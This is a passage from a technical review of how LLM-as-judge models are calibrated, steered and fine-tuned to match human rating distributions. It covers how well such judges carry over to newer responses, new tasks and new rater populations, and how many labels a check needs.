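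The vectors helped more than clear instructions did. The adapted judges outperformed the same models given the full guideline, which had mixed effects on bias and personalization. Developers would learn more from an experiment that combined the vectors with the full guideline, but Janusko and colleagues trained the vectors only with the short rubric or with none. With no rubric, the adapted Qwen did slightly better, though the researchers had also changed how they read its answer. Llama's alpha on toxicity fell from 0.752 to 0.583.

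They also tested the toxicity vectors on ToxiGen, a set of short texts that people have rated for toxicity. On 940 texts, the adapted Qwen3.5-9B had an alpha of 0.619 and the adapted Llama 3.1 8B had 0.410, while three of the four un-adapted judges scored below zero. This is encouraging because the vectors were trained only on shopping conversations. But the un-adapted judges again had the short rubric, and learning to use its scale correctly would help on any toxicity dataset. A comparison with un-adapted judges given the full guideline would show how much else carried over.

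None of these tests measured the spread of ratings, and the training target was only a rounded mean.

### Correcting one layer

Human-Residual Steering, the method that Lyu and colleagues propose, changes the judge's internal activity. Qwen2.5-7B passes each text through 28 layers, and each layer hands the next a list of 3,584 numbers. Steering adds a correction to this list at one layer, just before the judge gives its rating:

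$$h' = h + \alpha V a(x)$$

Here *h* is the original list and *V* contains a few learned directions, usually eight. For each text *x*, a small linear function computes *a*(*x*), which sets how far to move in each direction. The constant *α* sets the overall strength. The function takes the judge's internal numbers as input as well as its rating logits, so unlike calibration, it can correct two texts differently even when the judge gave them the same probabilities.

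Lyu and colleagues first checked how far a correction at one layer could reduce the mean distance if it used the test items' own human ratings. The distance fell from 0.565 to 0.179, or to 0.241 when the corrections had to share eight directions. This isn't very surprising, as there are only three to six rating logits to move and the right answer is already known. When steering had to predict the correction from the text, the distance was 0.352. Predicting what the raters will say is much harder than getting the model to express it.

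The next table compares the methods on six of the 14 tasks. The last column is their reimplementation of the fine-tuning method from Chen and colleagues. Each figure is a Jensen–Shannon distance, averaged over three runs:

| Task | Un-tuned | Temperature | Dirichlet | Steering | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary consistency (SummEval) | 0.772 | 0.622 | 0.209 | 0.159 | 0.179 |
| Ethical judgments (Scruples) | 0.683 | 0.517 | 0.375 | 0.348 | 0.343 |
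| Inference (ChaosNLI) | 0.371 | 0.220 | 0.214 | 0.198 | 0.184 |
| Helpfulness (HelpSteer2) | 0.542 | 0.469 | 0.448 | 0.432 | 0.417 |
| Code preferences (HelpSteer3) | 0.641 | 0.608 | 0.576 | 0.546 | 0.519 |
| Sentiment (DynaSent) | 0.342 | 0.360 | 0.324 | 0.302 | 0.269 |
| Mean of all 14 tasks | 0.565 | 0.476 | 0.377 | 0.352 | 0.338 |

Steering beat Dirichlet calibration on 13 of 14 tasks, and fine-tuning beat steering on 13. Across four judges from three model families, steering beat the best calibrator in 46 of 52 comparisons. The average margins were only about 0.02, but Lyu and colleagues chose the best calibrator for each task using the test results, which made it harder to beat.

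Steering trains at most 115,000 parameters, compared with 10.1 million for fine-tuning, but it does not always take less time. On HelpSteer2, the whole steering procedure took about 189 minutes and fine-tuning took 210 to 240. About two hours of the steering time was spent computing good starting directions, although random ones worked equally well in the one test that compared them. On ChaosNLI, steering took 238 minutes and fine-tuning took 111. A steered judge also runs some of its layers twice for every verdict.

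Both methods require access to the model's internals, so a developer who can steer a judge can usually fine-tune it too. Steering is more attractive when one model is the judge for many tasks, because each correction is small to store and easy to remove.

### How close calibration comes to fine-tuning

Dirichlet calibration achieves most of the average reduction that fine-tuning does:

$$\frac{0.565 - 0.377}{0.565 - 0.338} = \frac{0.188}{0.227} \approx 83\%$$

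For this 7-billion-parameter judge, then, most of the improvement in distance was available without learning anything new about individual texts.

The share of fine-tuning's gain that calibration achieved varies widely between tasks: it was 95% on summary consistency, where most ratings are 5s, but only 25% on sentiment. Leaving out the two SummEval tasks dominated by 5s lowers the overall figure from 83% to 77%. The share also depends on how bad the un-tuned judge was. Measured from the temperature-scaled judge's 0.476, Dirichlet calibration achieves 72% of the remaining gain. Lyu and colleagues used one fixed prompt without examples, and a better prompt might have shrunk the part of the gain that every method shares.

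The remaining gap between 0.377 and 0.338 may also matter more than it appears. Most of the tasks have about three raters per item, so even a perfect judge would have a distance well above zero. If a population splits 60/40, a judge that predicts exactly 60/40 will average a distance of about 0.20 from panels of three. If that were the typical minimum, the calibrated judge would be 0.18 above it and the fine-tuned judge 0.14.

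Calibration looks much weaker when the aim is to rank texts. On the 11 tasks with ordered ratings, Lyu and colleagues measured the rank correlation between each judge's expected rating and the raters' mean:

| Method | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Un-tuned | 0.449 |
| *SAJA*, the better of two versions | 0.474 |
| Steering | 0.579 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.630 |

By this measure, *SAJA* achieved 14% of fine-tuning's gain and steering achieved 72%. *SAJA* is a different calibrator from the Dirichlet one and had at most 1,500 labelled items per task, fewer than steering had on the larger tasks, so the 14% and the 83% aren't directly comparable. But a large gap should be expected, because if the judge has missed what the raters liked about a text, a function of its scores can't recover it. Similarly, on emotion labels, correcting the un-tuned models' outputs left them well behind the fine-tuned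 one.

The number of labels matters as well. Lyu and colleagues repeated the training on three tasks with fewer labelled items. The scores below are the ranked probability score for the first two tasks and the Brier score for sentiment, and lower is better:

| Task | Labelled items | Un-tuned | Dirichlet | Steering | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot skills (FLASK) | 100 | 0.960 | 0.557 | 0.566 | 0.575 |
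| Summary coherence | 100 | 1.095 | 0.611 | 0.576 | 0.602 |
| Sentiment | 100 | 0.728 | 0.501 | 0.505 | 0.510 |
| Sentiment | 1,000 | 0.728 | 0.491 | 0.482 | 0.451 |

With 100 labelled items, or about 300 to 500 individual ratings, calibration was as good a choice as fine-tuning. Its score was within 0.011 of what calibration achieved with the full training data. With 1,000 items, fine-tuning was clearly better on the one task tested.

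The comparison at 100 items probably favors steering and fine-tuning. Both used a separate validation set to decide when to stop training, and that set kept all its labels (3,707 items for sentiment). Dirichlet calibration chose its settings by cross-validation within the 100 items, so it's the only one of the three that used just 100 labeled items.

The 83% also comes from a single model released in 2024 and may not hold for current ones. A stronger judge that already detects what raters care about, but uses the scale differently, could get a larger share of the benefit from calibration. Lyu and colleagues' largest judge had 14 billion parameters, and they didn't report a fine-tuned version of it.

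## Does the gain carry over to new tasks, raters and responses?

A fine-tuned judge usually keeps most of its advantage when it scores text from newer models. It can lose the advantage entirely on a different task, and few experiments have tested it with a different population of raters. Newer models make different mistakes, so the features that used to mark a bad reply may no longer do so. On a new task with a different standard, the judge may keep applying the one it learned. New raters may have different preferences even when they follow the same instructions.

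### Responses from newer models

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on responses from one generation of models and tested them on responses from another. Their main dataset, DeepScaleR, has 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers. The older, weaker models solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the newer, stronger ones solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair contains a correct and an incorrect response from the same model. A judge sees each pair in both orders and scores a point only if it picks the correct response both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

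They tuned three judges, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, in three ways. GPT-4o first wrote several verdicts with explanations for each training pair. In supervised fine-tuning, the judge imitated the verdicts that were right. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it saw a right and a wrong verdict side by side and learned to make the right one more likely relative to the wrong one. The third method combined the two. The table gives the average score of the three judges on problems they had not seen in training:

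| Training method | Older answers, tested on older | Older answers, tested on newer | Newer answers, tested on newer | Newer answers, tested on older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 46.5% | 43.5% | 44.6% | 44.2% |
| DPO | 54.8% | 51.4% | 56.6% | 54.4% |
| Both | 62.2% | 57.9% | 63.8% | 61.6% |

Judges trained on older answers scored an average of 3.6 points lower on newer ones. Without tuning, the same models also dropped, from 35.1% to 31.6%, so the newer answers seem to be harder for any judge. Singh, Xu and colleagues instead take the tuned judges' drop as a failure to generalize. Every judge trained on older answers still beat its untuned version on the newer ones, by 6 to 28 points.

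A better measure of the harm from outdated training is how much a judge trained on newer answers outscores one trained on older answers. This difference averaged 4 points and ranged from 0.3 to 7.6. It was smallest for supervised fine-tuning, which also had the smallest gain to lose. For all three models, an outdated judge trained with both methods still beat an up-to-date one trained by supervised fine-tuning alone. Judges trained on newer answers lost only about 1 point on older ones, so a developer who retrains a judge can usually stop using the old one.

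Continuing to train an existing judge worked less well than training a new one from scratch. Singh, Xu and colleagues trained the outdated DPO judges for one additional pass on the newer answers. Their scores on newer answers rose by 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points, while training from scratch on those answers added 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4. The researchers' conclusion that the advantage of starting again largely disappears contradicts these scores. But the comparison was uneven because the judges trained from scratch made three passes, and a longer update might have raised the existing judges' scores more.

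The loss was clearer on unfamiliar questions. The tuned judges scored an average of 4.9 points higher on problems from their training set than on new problems, even though all the answers were new to them. The untuned models' scores differed by only 0.3 points between the two sets, so the problems were about equally hard. The tuned judges had presumably memorized some solutions. A test set that shares questions with the training data will therefore make a judge look better than it is.

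On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, the pattern was the same but the effects were smaller. Retraining on newer answers added 1.3 to 4.4 points.

Both datasets have verifiable answers, so they are limited evidence about subjective tasks. The correct solution to a mathematics problem is the same whoever writes it up, and an answer key can label new responses for free. A developer who wants to update a judge for subjective tasks has to pay people for new ratings. Such a judge may also rely on cues that newer models change all at once. If the thorough replies in its training data were also the long ones, it may have learned to reward length, and it will then misjudge a new chatbot that pads every reply. The loss on subjective tasks could therefore be larger or smaller than 4 points. In *Beyond the Binary* (2024), a standard reward model predicted people's preferences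 significantly worse on prompts with several acceptable answers, which gives some reason for caution.

### New tasks and new instructions

The best-known criticism of fine-tuned judges comes from Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*. They took four judges built on open models from 2023 and ran them on one another's tests. JudgeLM and PandaLM had learned to compare two replies, Prometheus to score one reply, and Auto-J to do both. The last column shows accuracy on pairs in which the wrong answer looks more polished than the right one:

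| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Prometheus's test (correlation) | Misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 82% | 68% | 0.40 | 31% |
| PandaLM | 66% | 69% | 0.42 | 27% |
| Auto-J | 78% | 72% | 0.61 | 28% |
| Prometheus | 54% | 45% | 0.86 | 25% |
| GPT-4, un-tuned | 84% | 76% | 0.74 | 73% |

Prometheus did better than GPT-4 on its own test but badly on the other tests. On the misleading pairs, all four fine-tuned judges chose the better response less than half the time, apparently because they had learned to favor polished writing.

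The fine-tuned judges had also largely stopped following instructions. When Huang and colleagues rewrote the prompts to ask about hallucinations or toxicity, Auto-J and Prometheus usually did no better than with their original prompts. When told to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, JudgeLM and PandaLM still gave the verdict first. An ordinary text classifier trained on JudgeLM's data reached 81% on JudgeLM's test, almost the same as JudgeLM. Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had turned each language model into a task-specific classifier.

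Most of the comparisons set the judges against GPT-4, a much stronger model, instead of their own un-tuned versions, so they don't directly measure how much of the gain from fine-tuning carries over. GPT-4 also supplied the labels for JudgeLM's test, which favours GPT-4 there. Auto-J, which was trained on both formats, carried over better than the others and beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test. Its larger size may explain this, but the variety in its training data may also have helped.

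Later evidence partly confirms the criticism. For example, the two judges trained on HelpSteer3 critiques got worse on LitBench. The ToxiGen and JudgeBench results are inconclusive because neither test compared the trained judges fairly with their untuned versions.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found a benefit that does seem to carry over. They tested whether judges contradict themselves, which requires no human labels. Each of 650 questions had six answers, and judges compared every pair in both orders. The table shows how often the verdict changed with the order on the harder version of the test, where a single model wrote all six answers:

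| Un-tuned model | Verdict changed | Fine-tuned judge | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 69% | M-Prometheus-3B | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 69% | JudgeLRM-3B | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82% | M-Prometheus-7B | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82% | JudgeLRM-7B | 64% |
| Mistral-7B | 77% | Prometheus-7B | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | Skywork-Critic-8B | 44% |

Five of the six fine-tuned judges were more consistent than the models they came from. But Qwen3-4B, a newer un-tuned model with only 4 billion parameters, changed its verdict on 39% of pairs, fewer than any of the six. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict on 25%. A developer might have gained more consistency by switching to a newer model than by fine-tuning.

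Feng and colleagues also counted the fewest verdicts that would have to change for the judge's choices to form a consistent ranking. This count adds little beyond order effects, because any pair that gets conflicting verdicts when the two responses are swapped needs at least one change. Skywork-Critic needed 6.64 changes per question, 6.60 of them because of order effects.

A judge can also be consistent without agreeing with people, for example by always picking the longer answer. Among 13 models that had not been fine-tuned, the more consistent ones made fewer errors on questions with known labels. This may not hold for fine-tuned judges, which can learn a shortcut and apply it consistently. Human verdicts conflicted on 33% of the harder pairs when the two answers were shown in the opposite order. Feng and colleagues treat this as a sign that human labels are unreliable, but different people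 judged each order, so the figure includes ordinary differences of opinion.

### Moving a calibrator to another task

A developer who has calibrated an un-tuned judge on one task may hope to reuse the calibrator on another. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested such reuse on eight kinds of task, including arithmetic, coding and summarization. Eight small judges stated the probability that each answer was correct. In each of 448 transfers, the researchers fitted a calibrator on 24 answers from one task and tested it on 24 from another.

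Besides temperature scaling, they tried Platt scaling, which multiplies the logit by one number and adds another. Adding a number raises or lowers every probability, so Platt scaling can also correct a judge that is too generous. The Brier score here is the version in which a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25:

| Calibrator | Source of labels | Average Brier score | Transfers it made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
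| None | – | 0.414 | – |
| Temperature | One other task | 0.267 | 13% |
| Platt | One other task | 0.362 | 34% |
| Temperature | All seven other tasks | 0.251 | 17% |
| Temperature | 16 answers from the new task | 0.243 | 9% |
| Platt | 16 answers from the new task | 0.278 | 12% |

Platt scaling transfers badly to new tasks because the constant it adds depends on how often answers were correct in the old task. A fit that raises 50% to 80% on a task where most answers were right will do the same on a task where most are wrong. Temperature scaling adds no constant, so it always leaves 50% unchanged.

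The best calibrator did only slightly better than forecasting 50% for every answer. Most of the improvement therefore came from making overconfident judges less confident, which is why 16 labels were enough. Four stronger judges were less overconfident to begin with, and applying Platt scaling fitted on one task to another made their results worse in 55% of cases.

Afrin and Shihab also tested whether a developer can predict a bad transfer from the difference in the share of correct answers between the two tasks. The difference's correlation with harm was 0.25, too weak to distinguish from zero, and it fell to 0.09 when another model wrote the answers. In their example of how this predictor can fail, a judge gives half the answers a 25% chance of being correct and the other half 75%. Both figures are accurate on the old task, but on the new task the first group is correct 75% of the time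 and the second 25%. Half of all answers are correct on each task, so the difference is zero, yet every probability is off by 50 points on the new task.

The labels in these tests came from correctness checks, not human raters. The problem is likely to be at least as bad with ratings. For example, a calibrator trained on SummEval, where most consistency ratings are 5s, would give misleading results on any task where 5s are rare.

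### Raters from another population

Test ratings normally come from the same pool of raters as the training ratings, so a judge can match the test ratings perfectly and still be wrong about the people its verdicts affect. Suppose 65% of people in one country prefer a cautious reply to a medical question, while 40% do in another. A judge trained on ratings from the first country predicts exactly 65%. Its KL divergence is 0 there, the lowest possible value, but 0.13 in the second country, where it also predicts the wrong majority preference.

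More ratings from the first country would only make the judge surer of 65%. Ratings from both countries allow a blend, but the developer has to choose the weights. If the first country gets a weight of *w*, the blended share is

$$0.65\,w + 0.40\,(1-w)$$

The cautious reply wins whenever *w* is above 0.4. If the countries are weighted equally, it wins narrowly with 52.5%, although most people in the second country prefer the other reply. The countries could also be weighted by number of users, by population, or by who suffers if the advice is wrong. A developer can estimate the 65% and the 40% statistically, but choosing *w* means deciding whom the judge should represent. The developer could instead give each country its own judge, but would need enough ratings from both. Minorities within each country would still be outvoted.

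National populations clearly differ in their values. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used survey answers from 500 people in India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. A simple classifier identified a person's country from the answers 89% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But it combined answers to dozens of questions, so it could succeed even if the countries differed only a little on each. The result also doesn't show how much these differences affect ratings of chatbot replies.

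Evidence from judges themselves is thin. Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, showed Americans two versions of an often toxic comment that mentioned different groups, such as two religions, and asked whether a moderator should treat them alike. They trained classifiers on each demographic group's labels and tested them on every group. These are balanced accuracies, for which guessing gives 50%:

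| Trained on | Tested on non-white raters | Tested on white raters |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white raters | 55.6% | 58.1% |
| White raters | 58.4% | 66.5% |

Across gender, race, age and politics, classifiers had no consistent advantage in predicting labels from the group they were trained on. For example, the classifier trained on white raters' labels did better on both racial groups, and the one trained on people under 38 predicted older people's labels better than the one trained on older people did.

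This doesn't show that a change of raters is harmless. The labels in this experiment were guesses about what the average American would say, so all the groups were trying to predict the same thing. Lerner and colleagues also adjusted each classifier's cut-off to suit the group it was tested on, which removes the effect of any difference in how often groups say yes. The classifiers were also too weak to reveal subtle differences in taste.

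*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) used personal preferences from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with chatbots and rated the replies. The researchers tuned a copy of each of two general reward models on raters from one country at a time, then tested it on other people from the same country. Averaged over seven countries, including Chile, Mexico and Israel, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 58.6% to 62.1%. The larger model, with 8 billion parameters, improved only from 62.6% to 62.9%.

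The small model may have gained for reasons unrelated to nationality, such as getting used to PRISM's conversations. Oh and colleagues don't report tuning it on a *different* country's raters, which would have tested this. Some test groups were also tiny, because the researchers required only slightly more than 20 people per country and kept 15% of them for testing, which can mean three or four people.

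Another of their results suggests that preferences overlap a good deal. When they trained the small model only on pairs where the country's raters disagreed with the general model, the small model's accuracy fell to 47%. It had learned to reverse the general model's verdicts, including the many that the country's raters agreed with.

PRISM is broader than the early collections it was meant to improve on. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) compares its 1,500 participants with 28 in one well-known study and 40 in another. But according to Agarwal and colleagues, over 40% of PRISM's participants came from Britain and the United States, and *PRISM-X* (2026) describes census-matched samples in only two countries. Switching to another reward model is unlikely to correct such imbalances. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) ranked demographic groups by how closely each model's scores matched their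 opinions, and the order was similar for every model. Learning each rater's habits separately doesn't solve the problem either, because *Labels have Human Values* (2026) points out that such models scale poorly to populations they haven't seen.

A direct test would be to train a judge on one country's rating distributions and score it against another's. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes suitable data, in which 173 people in the United States and India rated 990 chatbot conversations for safety, with 60 to 70 ratings per conversation. Splitting each conversation's ratings by country should leave enough to compare the spread as well as the majority verdict. A judge trained on American ratings would need to be compared with a judge trained on Indian ratings, with its own un-tuned version, and with a second panel of Indian raters.

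### Noticing the failures, and how many labels a check needs

These failures show up in different ways. A judge that has stopped following instructions is the easiest to detect, because the test needs no labels. The test is to have the judge rate the same replies for brevity and then for thoroughness. If its verdicts hardly change, it is applying its old standard regardless of the prompt. Checking whether the verdicts change when the replies are shown in the opposite order also needs no labels.

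Outdated training is harder to spot. During reinforcement learning, a typical sign is that the judge's scores keep rising while people see no improvement. Otherwise, a developer needs people to rate some of the new model's replies. Running the un-tuned judge on the same replies helps explain any drop in the tuned judge's agreement with those ratings. If both versions do worse by the same amount, the new replies are harder to judge.

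The number of labels depends on the size of the drop. If a judge's accuracy used to be *p*<sub>0</sub> and is now *p*<sub>1</sub>, a standard formula gives the number of new pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting the change:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_0-p_1)^2}$$

For a judge that used to score 75%:

| Drop in accuracy | New labelled pairs |
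|---|---|
| 10 points | about 160 |
| 5 points | about 610 |
| 4 points | about 950 |
| 3 points | about 1,670 |

A few hundred labels will therefore reveal a serious failure but will often miss a loss of 4 points, the average loss from outdated training in the mathematics tests. Noisy labels increase the number needed. If a fifth of the labels contradict the majority view, a true drop of 10 points looks like 6, and detecting it takes about 430 pairs instead of 160.

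Formal guarantees require many more labels. Afrin and Shihab derived a test that declares a transferred calibrator unfit only when there is 95% confidence that its error exceeds a set limit. With 1,024 labels from each task, the test caught just 13% of the unfit calibrators. Their results suggest using the first 16 labels to fit a new temperature instead.

A mismatch with new raters doesn't show up in the old data, so checking for one has to start with ratings from the new population. A first test can compare the judge's average predicted share with the share in those ratings. In the medical example, the prediction is off by 25 points, and about 30 people would usually be enough to reveal the error if such questions all leaned the same way. Detecting a 10-point error takes about 200 ratings.

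Those figures assume that every rating comes from a different person. If each person gives *k* ratings, and *ρ* is the correlation between one person's ratings, *n* ratings are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 200 ratings from ten people are worth about 69. It's better to ask many people a few questions each.

To check whether the judge predicts the spread of ratings correctly, a developer needs at least two raters per item. The judge's probabilities imply how often two raters should disagree, and the developer can compare the average of this rate across items with how often the raters actually disagreed. With 200 items, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. This comparison tests the overall rate of disagreement, but checking whether the judge predicts disagreement on the right items requires more than two raters per item.
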